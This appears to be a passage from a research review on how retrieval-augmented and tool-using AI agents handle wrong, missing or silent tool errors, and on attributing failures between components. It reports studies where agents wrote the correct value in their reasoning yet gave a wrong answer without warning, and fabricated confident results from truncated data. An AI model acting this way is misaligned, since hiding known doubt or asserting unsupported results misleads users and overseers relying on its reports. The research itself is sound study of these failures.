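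If the method works as intended, about 90% of questions should have at least one passage above the cutoff. The share was 91.1% on Natural Questions but 61.4% on TAT-QA, a set of financial questions. Geissler and colleagues explain that on TAT-QA, BM25 often failed to put the correct passage among its ten results. The calibration used only correct passages that the retriever had found, so it couldn't account for those the retriever missed. Filtering lowered the share of answers rated consistent from 65.3% to 49.7% on TAT-QA, but raised it from 53.0% to 59.5% on ExpertQA, where the retriever did well.

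Retrieval scores can reflect doubt about the passages found, but a guarantee about missed passages requires knowing how often the retriever misses. If an unusually low share of questions have a trusted passage, that is a useful warning about a whole collection, but it doesn't identify which questions had a better page available.

### Agreement with a passage and its truth

Many of these results make sense if low entropy indicates that the model's answers agree with the passage, whether or not the passage is true. The passage is part of the model's input, so if the model copies "Wembley" from a false page every time, the entropy is zero, as it would be if it copied "Old Trafford" from a true page every time.

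Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this prediction by measuring abstention instead of entropy. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered the same questions with different passages. In the missing condition, none of the five passages contained the answer. In the misleading condition, Setiawan replaced the correct name in one passage with a wrong one. For example, a biography of the singer Tami Lynn had her name changed to Anne Archer and was otherwise left the same.

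When the prompt told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions in the missing condition but 41.6% in the misleading one. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name. The models therefore almost always noticed when an answer was absent but often failed to notice when it was false. Asking them to reason about sufficiency first lowered the answer rate in the misleading condition only to 37.8%. A small drop is expected, because the misleading context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition.

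Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because in the second version of the test by Soudani and colleagues, entropy fell even when the passage contradicted the new answer. After retrieval, semantic entropy on PopQA was 3.822 for answers the passage contradicted and 3.161 for answers that had changed to match it. Having any passage seems to lower entropy, and agreeing with it seems to lower entropy further.

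Conflict with prior knowledge also seems to raise uncertainty in some cases. On TriviaQA, when retrieval turned right answers into wrong ones, predictive entropy rose from 0.945 to 1.325 for Llama 2 and from 0.791 to 1.173 for Mistral. These increases may reflect conflict between the retrieved passages and the models' prior knowledge, but they could also reflect differences in wording. Soudani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so a longer wording of the right answer could count as wrong. Longer or more varied wording would raise predictive entropy without any doubt about the facts. For Llama 2, the two measures based on meaning hardly changed. Mistral's semantic entropy rose significantly with BM25, from 4.173 to 4.356, which is better evidence of real conflict, but the effect is small.

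Setiawan's results are another partial exception. Averaged over all prompts and checks, models abstained on 81.7% of misleading HotpotQA questions, compared with 52.4% for Natural Questions. HotpotQA questions require a chain of facts, and a swapped name often breaks the chain. The models may have detected that the text no longer fitted together, without being able to identify the right name.

A system can also explicitly compare its answer with the model's prior knowledge. Setiawan had each model answer without any passages as well, and made the system abstain if the model was fairly confident and the two answers differed. This cut the share of questions answered in the misleading condition from 41.6% to 13.3%. But the share answered with good passages also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%, because the models' memories were often wrong too. Without passages, they correctly answered only 12% of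 the questions used in the misleading condition. The check relies on memory to catch the retriever's errors, but people usually add a retriever because memory is unreliable. Larger models should have more reliable memories, but Setiawan didn't test any.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026) apply the comparison less rigidly, to systems that answer questions about pictures with the help of retrieved text. They compute the probability of each word in an answer, such as "Canary Islands", four times: with the full input, without the picture, without the retrieved text, and without either. A small model trained on answers labelled right or wrong then turns these probabilities into a score. This method reached an average AUROC of 0.88, 3.8% better than other methods. It kept most of its advantage with a different retriever,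 but results were mixed with a different vision-language model. The four probabilities show how much an answer depends on the retrieved text, but the scoring model has to learn whether that dependence is a bad sign from labels provided by people who knew the right answers.

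## Tools and sub-agents: reported errors and silent errors

A retriever usually returns some passage even when the collection has no good one, but many tools return an error message when they fail. Such a *reported error* gives the agent an explicit sign that something went wrong. A *silent error* is a wrong result in the normal format, with no error message.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared how agents react to reported and silent errors by breaking their tools on purpose. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading account and a car's controls. At a chosen point, software between the agent and its tools introduced one of four faults. Three produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call. The fourth kept the result's format but changed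 its content, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. There were 1,920 trials, including runs without faults. A language model that didn't know which trials had faults then read the tool's result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Trials analysed | Agent treated it as a problem |
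|---|---|---|
| An error message | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents complained of a problem in 58.8% of the trials with silent errors, but also in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked (last row), so some of the complaints in the silent-error trials presumably had nothing to do with the error. If agents would have complained in 26.8% of the silent-error trials anyway, the error itself prompted a complaint in (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8) = 44% of the rest. The same correction gives 88% for reported errors. Treated as a yes-or-no signal, the agents' complaints have an AUROC of 0.66 for silent errors and 0.82 for reported ones.

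The rates for the three reported faults were within half a percentage point of each other, although a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result. The estimate for silent errors is rough, with a 95% interval from 45.7% to 71.2%, because the same 24 tasks recur throughout. The measure also depends on what agents write, so an agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it counts as not having noticed.

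Agents in this experiment reached the fault by different routes. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference by giving ten models the same recorded history of an e-commerce task, ending in a tool result that was correct, silently wrong or replaced by an error. The models then continued freely. In one example of a silent error, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens, and the profile tool returns "blockchain" as the user's interest instead of "local sports". Depending on the model, they completed 72% to 83% of tasks after a correct result, 51% to 56% after a reported error and 28% to 40% after a silent one.

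The models noticed 21% to 34% of the silent errors. This is lower than Kraishan's figure partly because Zhang and colleagues required the agent to both identify the anomaly and act on it. Agents noticed 34% of wrong numbers but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. A category like "blockchain" is a valid value by itself, so an agent can spot the error only by comparing it with the rest of the user's history.

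### Adopting a wrong result

Yang and colleagues measured how often wrong results from the search engine, sub-agent and code executor mentioned earlier end up in the final answer. They tested 14 models and changed only the part of each result that mattered for the answer.

For the search engine, they used 418 factual questions and had a language model rewrite the results to give a predetermined wrong answer. When an agent searched for the current German chancellor, the results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. They changed a central claim in the sub-agent's summary of *Attention Is All You Need* to say that the Transformer was based on convolution instead of attention. For the code executor, they multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. A result of 368.73 could come back as 442.48 or −442.48.

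The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer used the wrong content, out of those in which the agent received it. The *override rate* is the same share among items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The averages were:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
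| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A high adoption rate doesn't show that agents trust tools too much, because an agent that has never heard of a fact can do little better than accept a plausible search result. The override rate is more informative because the model already had another answer. But a recent web page should often override what a model learned in training, particularly about who holds an office. The override rate for search was 53.9% on facts that never change, which is harder to justify. For example, all 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

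The adoption rate for the code executor may include agents that detected the error but followed the prompt's instruction to use the executor to solve the problem. When six of the models received the same wrong numbers in the user's message, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. Yang and colleagues note that the two conditions also differed in tool access and in the structure of the exchange, so the source of the number may not explain the whole drop. But the models could evidently reject nearly all of these numbers in some circumstances. For search results and summaries, moving the content into the user's message made little difference.

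Agents were better at resisting errors they had some way to check. They adopted 56.3% of the executor's wrong numbers when the sign was right and 14.7% when it was reversed. They adopted 13.0% of wrong sums and 57.1% of wrong logarithms. They adopted 24.0% of the sub-agent's errors on papers published before every model's training data ended and 55.4% on papers published afterwards. One would expect this from re-estimation, since the agent can compare a summary or a number only with its own knowledge.

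But plausibility isn't the only thing that affects adoption. The adoption rate was 12.6% when the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, and 36.9% when they gave an invented name or an absurd number or date. An invented name at least fits the question, and an agent that doesn't recognize it may conclude that there is a new chancellor.

Being able to do a task did not reliably protect a model from a tool's errors. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without the executor, but wrong executor results overrode 60.2% of the answers it could get right. Muse Glimmer was about as accurate by itself (93.0%) and had an override rate of only 4.7%. But Muse Glimmer also adopted 67.7% of the wrong search results, so resistance to one tool's errors is weak evidence of resistance to another's.

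To see whether stronger models do better, Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and the override rate from 33.3% to 40.0%. Both ranges are below the averages in the table, but each model answered each question only once per condition, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is wide, from 13.6% to 54.5%. The companies have since released newer models.

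Errors accumulate when a task needs more than one tool. In 54 tasks, agents had to look up a literary fact, find its value in a table and use that value in a calculation. Six models were right more than 98% of the time when both tools returned correct results. When both returned wrong results, accuracy was 26.2% if the fact came from a sub-agent and 19.8% if it came from a search.

### Doubt that does not reach the answer

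Agents often made more tool calls when results were wrong, and with the code executor nearly every model did so. This suggests that agents noticed problems with some of the wrong results they still adopted in their final answers.

Yang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that came before answers with adopted errors. The fullest evidence comes from two Qwen3 models, because their developer makes the complete reasoning available:

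| Tool and model | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the right value | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 30B | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Search, 235B | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Code executor, 30B | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Code executor, 235B | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

In most of the executor cases, then, the model had written down the right number but reported a different one and gave no warning. Someone who saw only the answer would see no sign of the doubt. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers in which a model adopted an error from the search engine or executor contained a warning. The figure falls to 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of the answers in which it adopted a search engine error.

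These percentages cover only runs in which the agent adopted the error. Qwen3-235B did so in 19.2% of executor runs, and doubt may well have led it to reject the wrong number in many of the others. The conflict label also covers remarks about formatting and rounding, so it overstates how often the model expressed doubt about the value itself. For GPT and Gemini models, only summaries of the reasoning were available. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in 4.1% of executor cases, but this rate may be low because the summaries omit some conflicts.

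Activations also differ between correct executor results that a model accepts and wrong ones that it adopts. Probes on three models distinguished the two with AUROCs of at least 0.993. However, multiplying a number by an arbitrary factor can give it an unusual string of decimals, so the probes may have detected those decimals instead of doubt.

Changing the activations gave mixed results. Moving them slightly in the direction associated with wrong results lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%. Gemma 4 31B's adoption rate fell from 28% to 25%, but its accuracy also fell, from 17% to 7%. If the direction represented doubt about the number that the model could use, we would expect Gemma's accuracy to rise.

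Agents that followed up on their doubt succeeded more often. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, calling the tool again never returned the planted wrong value. Among runs in which the agent had noticed the error, 65.5% succeeded if it called the tool again and 38.7% if it didn't. This is only a correlation, as stronger models may both repeat more calls and solve more tasks. Repeating the call wasn't always enough, because some agents obtained good data and then replaced it with a rule of their own or added claims that the data didn't support.

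A study of software that withholds suspect results also measured confidence directly, in tests that attached warnings to those results.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence fell after a warning and many of them mentioned the warning, but 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" lowered this to 18.2%, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. The same prompt without a warning had no effect. So these agents seem to have needed both evidence of an error and an acceptable alternative to giving a number. This fits the two-stage account of abstention by Kumaran and colleagues, in which a model can have low confidence but follow a policy that doesn't take it into account.

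### Incomplete results

A result can also mislead by leaving something out. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine types of fault. Of the 2,100 runs, 45.6% ended in correct answers. Another 37.1% were honest failures, in which the agent gave no result or reported that the data were unavailable, and 17.3% were fabrications, in which it asserted a wrong or unsupported result.

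Fabrication was most common after truncated results, at 38.3%. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of \$32,000 instead of \$48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. An error message therefore makes a confident wrong answer less likely but doesn't rule it out.

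To check that the content of the result made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with a statement that the data were unavailable. In the main experiment, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs with truncated or malformed data. The researchers call it *silent ingestion* when an agent accepts bad data the first time it receives them and bases its answer on them.

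"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these cases. The agent correctly summed the rows it had received to get \$32,000, but it mistook those rows for the whole table. A confidence signal that checks whether an answer follows from the tool's output would rate such an answer highly, much as a model can have low entropy when it faithfully copies from a false passage.

### Does reasoning help?

Results on step-by-step reasoning appear to conflict. Yang and colleagues compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning versions and found lower adoption for all three tools:

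| Model | Search, without → with reasoning | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9% → 63.1% | 42.2% → 32.5% | 52.2% → 39.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7% → 57.7% | 38.6% → 35.5% | 37.9% → 19.2% |

Kraishan made the same kind of comparison within three model families and found that reasoning models noticed *fewer* faults, by 9.3 percentage points on average. For Qwen3, the share of faults noticed fell from 84.0% to 67.5%.

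An agent that recognizes a wrong value and silently replaces it counts as resisting the error in Yang's experiment but as failing to notice it in Kraishan's. Reasoning models may do this more often. In Kraishan's trials, they changed their next action after a fault 10.4 percentage points more often than their non-reasoning counterparts. In Yang's, the Qwen3 reasoning models almost never mentioned in their answers the conflicts they often noted in their reasoning. But Kraishan's comparison pools silent faults with reported ones, so it doesn't isolate the ability to spot a wrong value.

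The tasks may also matter. Without the executor, reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 65.6% to 87.6%, which gave the model a better number to compare with the tool's. Reasoning can't recalculate the fuel level of a simulated car in the same way. But better unaided answers can't explain the improvement on search questions, where accuracy without the tool rose only from 42.3% to 44.1%.

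In a third test of reasoning, Kaynar and colleagues had the same models act without writing any reasoning first. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% while the share of correct answers stayed the same, so confident wrong answers had replaced some honest failures. Together with Yang's results, this suggests that reasoning probably helps agents avoid at least some bad data. Reasoning had no detectable effect on whether Kraishan's agents completed their tasks, so the benefit probably depends on whether agents have anything to check the data against.

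### Instructions to check

Instructions to check a tool's results also helped in some experiments and not in others. Yang and colleagues tried three on six models. *Compare* told the agent to compare the result with what it already knew. *Verify* told it to respond to a conflict with one substantially different check, such as a new query or another way of doing the calculation. *Disclose* told it to state any conflict in its answer. The table gives the adoption rate for wrong results, followed by accuracy with correct ones:

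| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

Comparing tool results with memory did harm when the tools were right, as it did with retrieved passages. Verifying the results avoided this harm but did not prevent most of the adoption of wrong results.

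Kraishan added a line asking the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. The agent noticed 59.6% of silent errors with this line, compared with 60.6% without it. The result may differ from that of *Verify* partly because this line asked for a judgment, whereas *Verify* asked for new evidence. If a wrong balance looks normal, an agent can check it against its expectations and find nothing wrong.

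The choice of models could also explain much of the difference. Kraishan tested the line only on Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning. In Yang's experiment, *Verify* lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4 nano adopted wrong executor results by 29 points but had almost no effect on Gemma 4 31B. Zhu, Ma and colleagues found a similar spread in *When Tools Fail* (2026) with a prompt that warned of possible tool failures. When a tool's first result was silently wrong, the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25%, while MiniMax M2.7's went from 9.50% to 9.25%. The warning may have helped Gemini so much because some of the silent errors were fairly conspicuous, such as a negative number of items in stock.

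Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when access was denied, but with truncated results, where fabrication was more common, it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't know its data are incomplete won't see that the instruction applies.

A model may notice a tool's error and still fail the task. Zhang and colleagues had three models consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors and called the tool again more often, but their success rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't complete any more tasks.

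### Reliability labels and training

A tool's provider could label the result's reliability instead of relying on the agent to spot an error. Yang and colleagues attached such labels to wrong search results and told six models to consider the labels. Adoption of the wrong results was 75.4% with no label, 74.9% with "high" reliability and 70.3% with "low". With numerical labels, it was 73.7% for a reliability of 0.95 and 71.5% for 0.10. When the prompt didn't mention the labels, they had no significant effect on average.

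The models therefore used the labels, but far too little if a reliability of 0.10 meant that nine results in ten were wrong. The labels came with no explanation or track record, so the models had no basis for interpreting them. The models also had few alternatives on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Still, the experiment is a warning that passing a reliability score to a downstream model doesn't ensure that the model will give it the right weight.

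Training on search tasks produced no dependable improvement. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful answers from correct results raised its adoption of wrong results by 12 points, as one might expect if a model learns that the tool is always right. But the same examples lowered Gemma 4 31B's adoption by 6 points. Adding examples in which an agent resisted a wrong result didn't consistently help. Training models to prefer answers that resisted wrong results over answers that adopted them lowered adoption for all three models tested, by at most 5 points. These training runs used only a few hundred examples, so larger ones might do better.

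### Sub-agents and lost uncertainty

A sub-agent, unlike a calculator, has uncertainty of its own that it could pass on. *Lost in Communication*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests whether the orchestrator, the agent in charge that receives the sub-agent's reply and passes it on, has similar uncertainty. It applies four standard uncertainty measures to both agents, using three open-weight models and tasks involving factual knowledge, estimates of size and tool use. The two agents' uncertainties correlated only weakly, even when the content passed on was fixed. The abstract gives no coefficients, so it is unclear how weak the correlation was or how much it varied between tasks.

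If the argument from identical outputs is right, the orchestrator's entropy should correlate only weakly with the sub-agent's uncertainty, because the orchestrator receives only the reply. When its job is to pass on a date such as "1912", the date is easy to predict from the reply, so the orchestrator's entropy may be close to zero however unsure the sub-agent was. Some correlation could remain because the same questions are hard for both agents, or because the reply contains a word such as "probably".

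Shi and colleagues add that a hand-off transfers responsibility as well as information. A tool call may hide doubt about whether the tool was suitable, and a single form field may hide doubt about whether an agent extracted the value correctly.

Later agents may also restate an error until it is hard to recognize. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents to analyse company accounts. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency without seeing the accounts. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes \$71.2 billion instead of \$63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain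 disruptions.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked the output of each stage for suspicious claims without access to the accounts. It detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. The detection rate of a program that compared the numbers with the true ones also fell along the chain, from 91.9% to 67.1%.

Restatement probably explains some of this decline, since a percentage calculated from a wrong cost can't be checked without the original figure. But Singh and Pawar counted detections out of all 346 planted errors at every stage, though some may have dropped out of the text by the later stages. When they ran the chain with a different model and no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report. A detector can't flag a number that the writer has left out, so the fall from 72.0% to 50.9%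 likely overstates how much harder the remaining errors became to detect.

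## Deciding which component caused a failure

If a company report gives the wrong figure for Boeing's costs, the agent that extracted the figure may have made the mistake, or the agent that wrote the report may have misstated a correct figure. Working out which component erred is the problem of attribution, and it has to be solved before anyone can check whether confidence falls when a particular component errs.

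### A counterfactual test and its hard cases

The usual test is counterfactual. A component caused a failure if repairing its output, with the rest of the system unchanged, would have corrected the answer. Suppose a retriever returns a page that wrongly gives Wembley as Manchester United's home ground, and the reader (the language model that answers from the page) replies "Wembley". If the reader would have said "Old Trafford" when given the club's own page, the retriever caused the failure. In symbols, let $Y(a, b)$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, where $a = 1$ if the retriever's output is repaired, $b = 1$ if the reader's output is repaired, and each is 0 otherwise. The retriever caused the failure if $Y(0,0) = 0$ and $Y(1,0) = 1$.

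Sometimes repairing either component would be enough. For example, the retriever might return a long match report that mentions Old Trafford once and Wembley ten times. Either a clearer page or a more careful reader would have led to the right answer, so both components count as causes under the test.

In other cases, correcting the answer requires repairing both components. For example, if the page is false and the reader would also have misread the true page, repairing only one component leaves the answer wrong. By this test, neither component is a cause, although both are faulty.

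A downstream component may also have learned to offset upstream mistakes. Suppose a thermometer reads one degree too high, and a language model trained on its readings has learned to subtract a degree. If a technician fixes only the thermometer, the model will start to miss fevers. Someone judging by that result would leave the thermometer as it was, even though it is faulty.

### Repairing a captioning system by hand

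Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured the effect of such repairs in a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists words for what it finds in the picture, with a score for each. A language model, which doesn't see the picture, turns the words into 500 likely captions, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the picture best. Paid online workers corrected each component's output, the rest of the system ran on the corrected version, and workers rated the resulting captions. The results for 1,000 photographs were:

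| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. The reranker's large effect doesn't show that it was the worst component. Repairing it meant letting people choose the best of ten captions, which also let them avoid captions spoiled by the detector or the language model. A repair at the end of a chain can hide earlier mistakes as long as at least one caption is good. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no good caption among the ten.

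Some repairs made captions worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed that word, the language model wrote a caption about a person, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses. Correcting only the detector's verbs lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The language model had not necessarily learned to offset the detector's errors, since the developers had trained each component individually and an upstream mistake can also help by luck.

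The three separate repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, and making all three together gained 29.1. These totals could be this close even if many failures involved more than one component. A failure that either of two repairs would correct counts twice in the sum of the separate gains, and one that needs both repairs doesn't count at all, so the two kinds of failure can cancel out.

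### Dividing the blame between two components

A simpler system with only a retriever and a reader shows how much this can hide. Suppose its accuracy is:

| | Reader as built | Perfect reader |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever as built | 60% | 80% |
| Perfect retriever | 75% | 100% |

The value of a repair depends on the order. Perfecting the retriever gains 15 points if it comes first and 20 if the reader is already perfect. Perfecting the reader gains 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over the possible orders:

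$$\phi_{\text{retriever}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(75 - 60) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 80) = 17.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{reader}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(80 - 60) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 75) = 22.5$$

The two values add up to 40 points, the whole gap between the system as built and a perfect one. The calculation also treats the components alike, whichever comes first in the chain.

But 17.5 isn't the number of failures that the retriever caused. Suppose that repairs never spoil a right answer. Out of 100 questions, the system fails on 40, and the four accuracies are consistent with either of these breakdowns, as well as others in between:

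| What corrects the answer | Few shared failures | Many shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Only the retriever's repair | 15 | 0 |
| Only the reader's repair | 20 | 5 |
| Either repair | 0 | 15 |
| Both repairs together | 5 | 20 |

Under the counterfactual test, 35 of the 40 failures have a single cause in the left column, compared with only 5 in the right column. The Shapley values are the same for both columns, so distinguishing them requires tracking individual questions through all four versions of the system instead of comparing overall accuracies.

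The Shapley value also doesn't predict the benefit of a repair, since perfecting the retriever doesn't add 17.5 points in either order. A team that can perfect only one component should compare the gains from perfecting each one alone, which are 15 and 20 points. In practice, it should also consider how close to perfect each component could get for the same effort.

### Looking for the evidence inside a model

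Nobody can correct an image encoder's output by hand, because it consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers with no readable meaning. Researchers instead train probes to predict what an image shows from the model's activations at some point. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector of activations, and $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the numbers the probe learns. If the probe works on new images, the information was present at that point. If the model still answers wrongly, a later stage looks like the culprit.

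*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to two open-weight vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If a model calls a red traffic light green, it may never have encoded the red, or it may have encoded it and failed to use it. The researchers asked the models about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs and estimated what share of the errors had each cause.

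Their probe uses the language model's vectors, at every layer, for the part of the image that contains the object. Multiplying each vector by the matrix that normally produces the model's next-word scores ranks every word in its vocabulary. If the light is red, the vector's score is the share of other colour words that rank below "red". The probe averages these scores within each layer and combines the layers into a yes-or-no verdict. A second probe tests whether the model has located the object. Together, the two probes distinguished correct descriptions of objects from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

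Let $\phi = 1$ if the model really encoded the evidence for the right answer, and $M = 1$ if both probes detect it. The quantity of interest is $\mu = P(\phi = 1 \mid \text{error})$, the share of errors in which the evidence was encoded but unused. Since nobody can observe $\phi$, the estimator uses $M$ in its place:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers with } M = 1}{\text{number of wrong answers}}$$

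This gives 84.4% for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen.

Because the probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derive bounds. They make one copy of each image with noise added to the object and another with everything except the object blurred. If $M_-$ and $M_+$ are the probes' verdicts on these copies, and all probabilities refer to images that the model originally got wrong, then

$$1 - \frac{P(M = 0)}{P(M_- = 0)} \;\leq\; \mu \;\leq\; \frac{P(M = 1)}{P(M_+ = 1)}$$

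The lower bound matters more here. Let $q$ be the chance that the probes find nothing when the evidence really is missing. The evidence is missing in a share $1 - \mu$ of the errors, so $P(M = 0) \geq q(1 - \mu)$. Nobody can measure $q$, so they assume that it is at least as large as $P(M_- = 0)$, the rate at which the probes find nothing in the noisy copies. Rearranging gives the lower bound, which is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. (The upper bound rests on the mirror-image assumption that the probes detect evidence that is present at least as often as they detect it in the copies with blurred surroundings.)

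The assumption about $q$ could fail. A model might encode that an object is a banana but not its colour, and "yellow" could still rank high because bananas usually are yellow. The probe would then detect evidence that isn't there. Noise makes the banana itself harder to recognize, so the noisy copies may contain fewer such misleading cues than the original images. For LLaVA, the bound implies that the probes found nothing in about 69% of the noisy copies, but "most errors are unused evidence" would still hold if $q$ were as low as 32%. For Qwen, the same conclusion requires $q$ above 60%, so it is less secure.

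The definition of "encoded" is also lenient here, because the researchers give the probe the right answer and the object's location, while the language model has to find both itself. The probe scores each colour separately, so it could in principle detect evidence for both red and green in the same traffic light.

The researchers also increased the attention that the model paid to the object's part of the image while it processed the text. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had detected evidence and 12% of the others, but it also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates provides some independent support for the probes, since it suggests that they detect something relevant to the model's answers. But the intervention failed to correct about three quarters of the errors in which the model had supposedly left evidence unused. Some of the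 corrections may also be luck, since a model that changes its answer about a shape has only four other options.

If the estimates are roughly right, most of these errors arose downstream. The probes found the evidence in the language model's own layers, so it had already crossed the interface. Vo and colleagues likewise found, when they sorted failures, that models had usually recognized what was in the picture before they answered wrongly. The argument from identical outputs can't excuse high confidence in such cases, because the downstream model had information that should have changed its answer.

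### When a probe can read what the model can't

A successful probe doesn't always rule out the encoder as the cause of a failure, because the probe's task can be much easier than the model's. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a grid of coloured cells and asked for the corresponding table of numbers. On 12 × 12 grids with three colours, Qwen3-VL got 35% of the cells right, about what guessing would give. A small network trained on the output of its image encoder got every cell right on much denser 32 × 32 grids. The encoder had kept the information, but the probe had been trained on grids and read the vectors before a later layer compressed them. The language model had to work from the compressed vectors and keep its place while writing 144 numbers. Its accuracy generally fell as it moved right and down the grid, so it may have had as much trouble writing the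 table as identifying the colours.

On the densest grids, the encoder does seem to cause the failure. On 64 × 64 grids, the probes recovered only 55% to 73% of the cells, depending on the encoder. They did worst at fixed positions in the image, and cells that crossed the boundary between two patches were harder to recover than cells inside one. A more powerful probe might recover more, but a language model that receives these vectors is unlikely to do better without special training. Larger encoders didn't always retain more of the grid. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 400-million-parameter encoder retained less than the 300-million-parameter one.

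When vision-language models misread charts, the problem seems to arise as information passes from the image encoder to the language model. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, could decode the position of every point in a scatter plot from the image encoders of three models with 100% accuracy. Decoding from the language models' layers was less accurate, and accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision. When asked to list the coordinates in crowded plots, LLaVA-OneVision and Llama 3.2 got about 20% right, while InternVL3 remained nearly perfect.

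The researchers then tried to repair the upstream output by giving the models the correct coordinates as text. Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision became much better at most of the simple tasks, such as finding the distance between two points, but still made mistakes. The same repair made all three models worse at judging patterns across 16 to 128 points, such as whether two variables were strongly correlated. However, it also changed the task from judging how a cloud of points looks to calculating with a long list of numbers.

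Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) studied diagrams of labelled shapes connected by arrows. In a pilot experiment, some probes achieved nearly perfect accuracy by detecting whatever colour was in a patch, without identifying the shape in question. They fixed this by adding diagrams in which that shape was missing and training the probe to recognize its absence.

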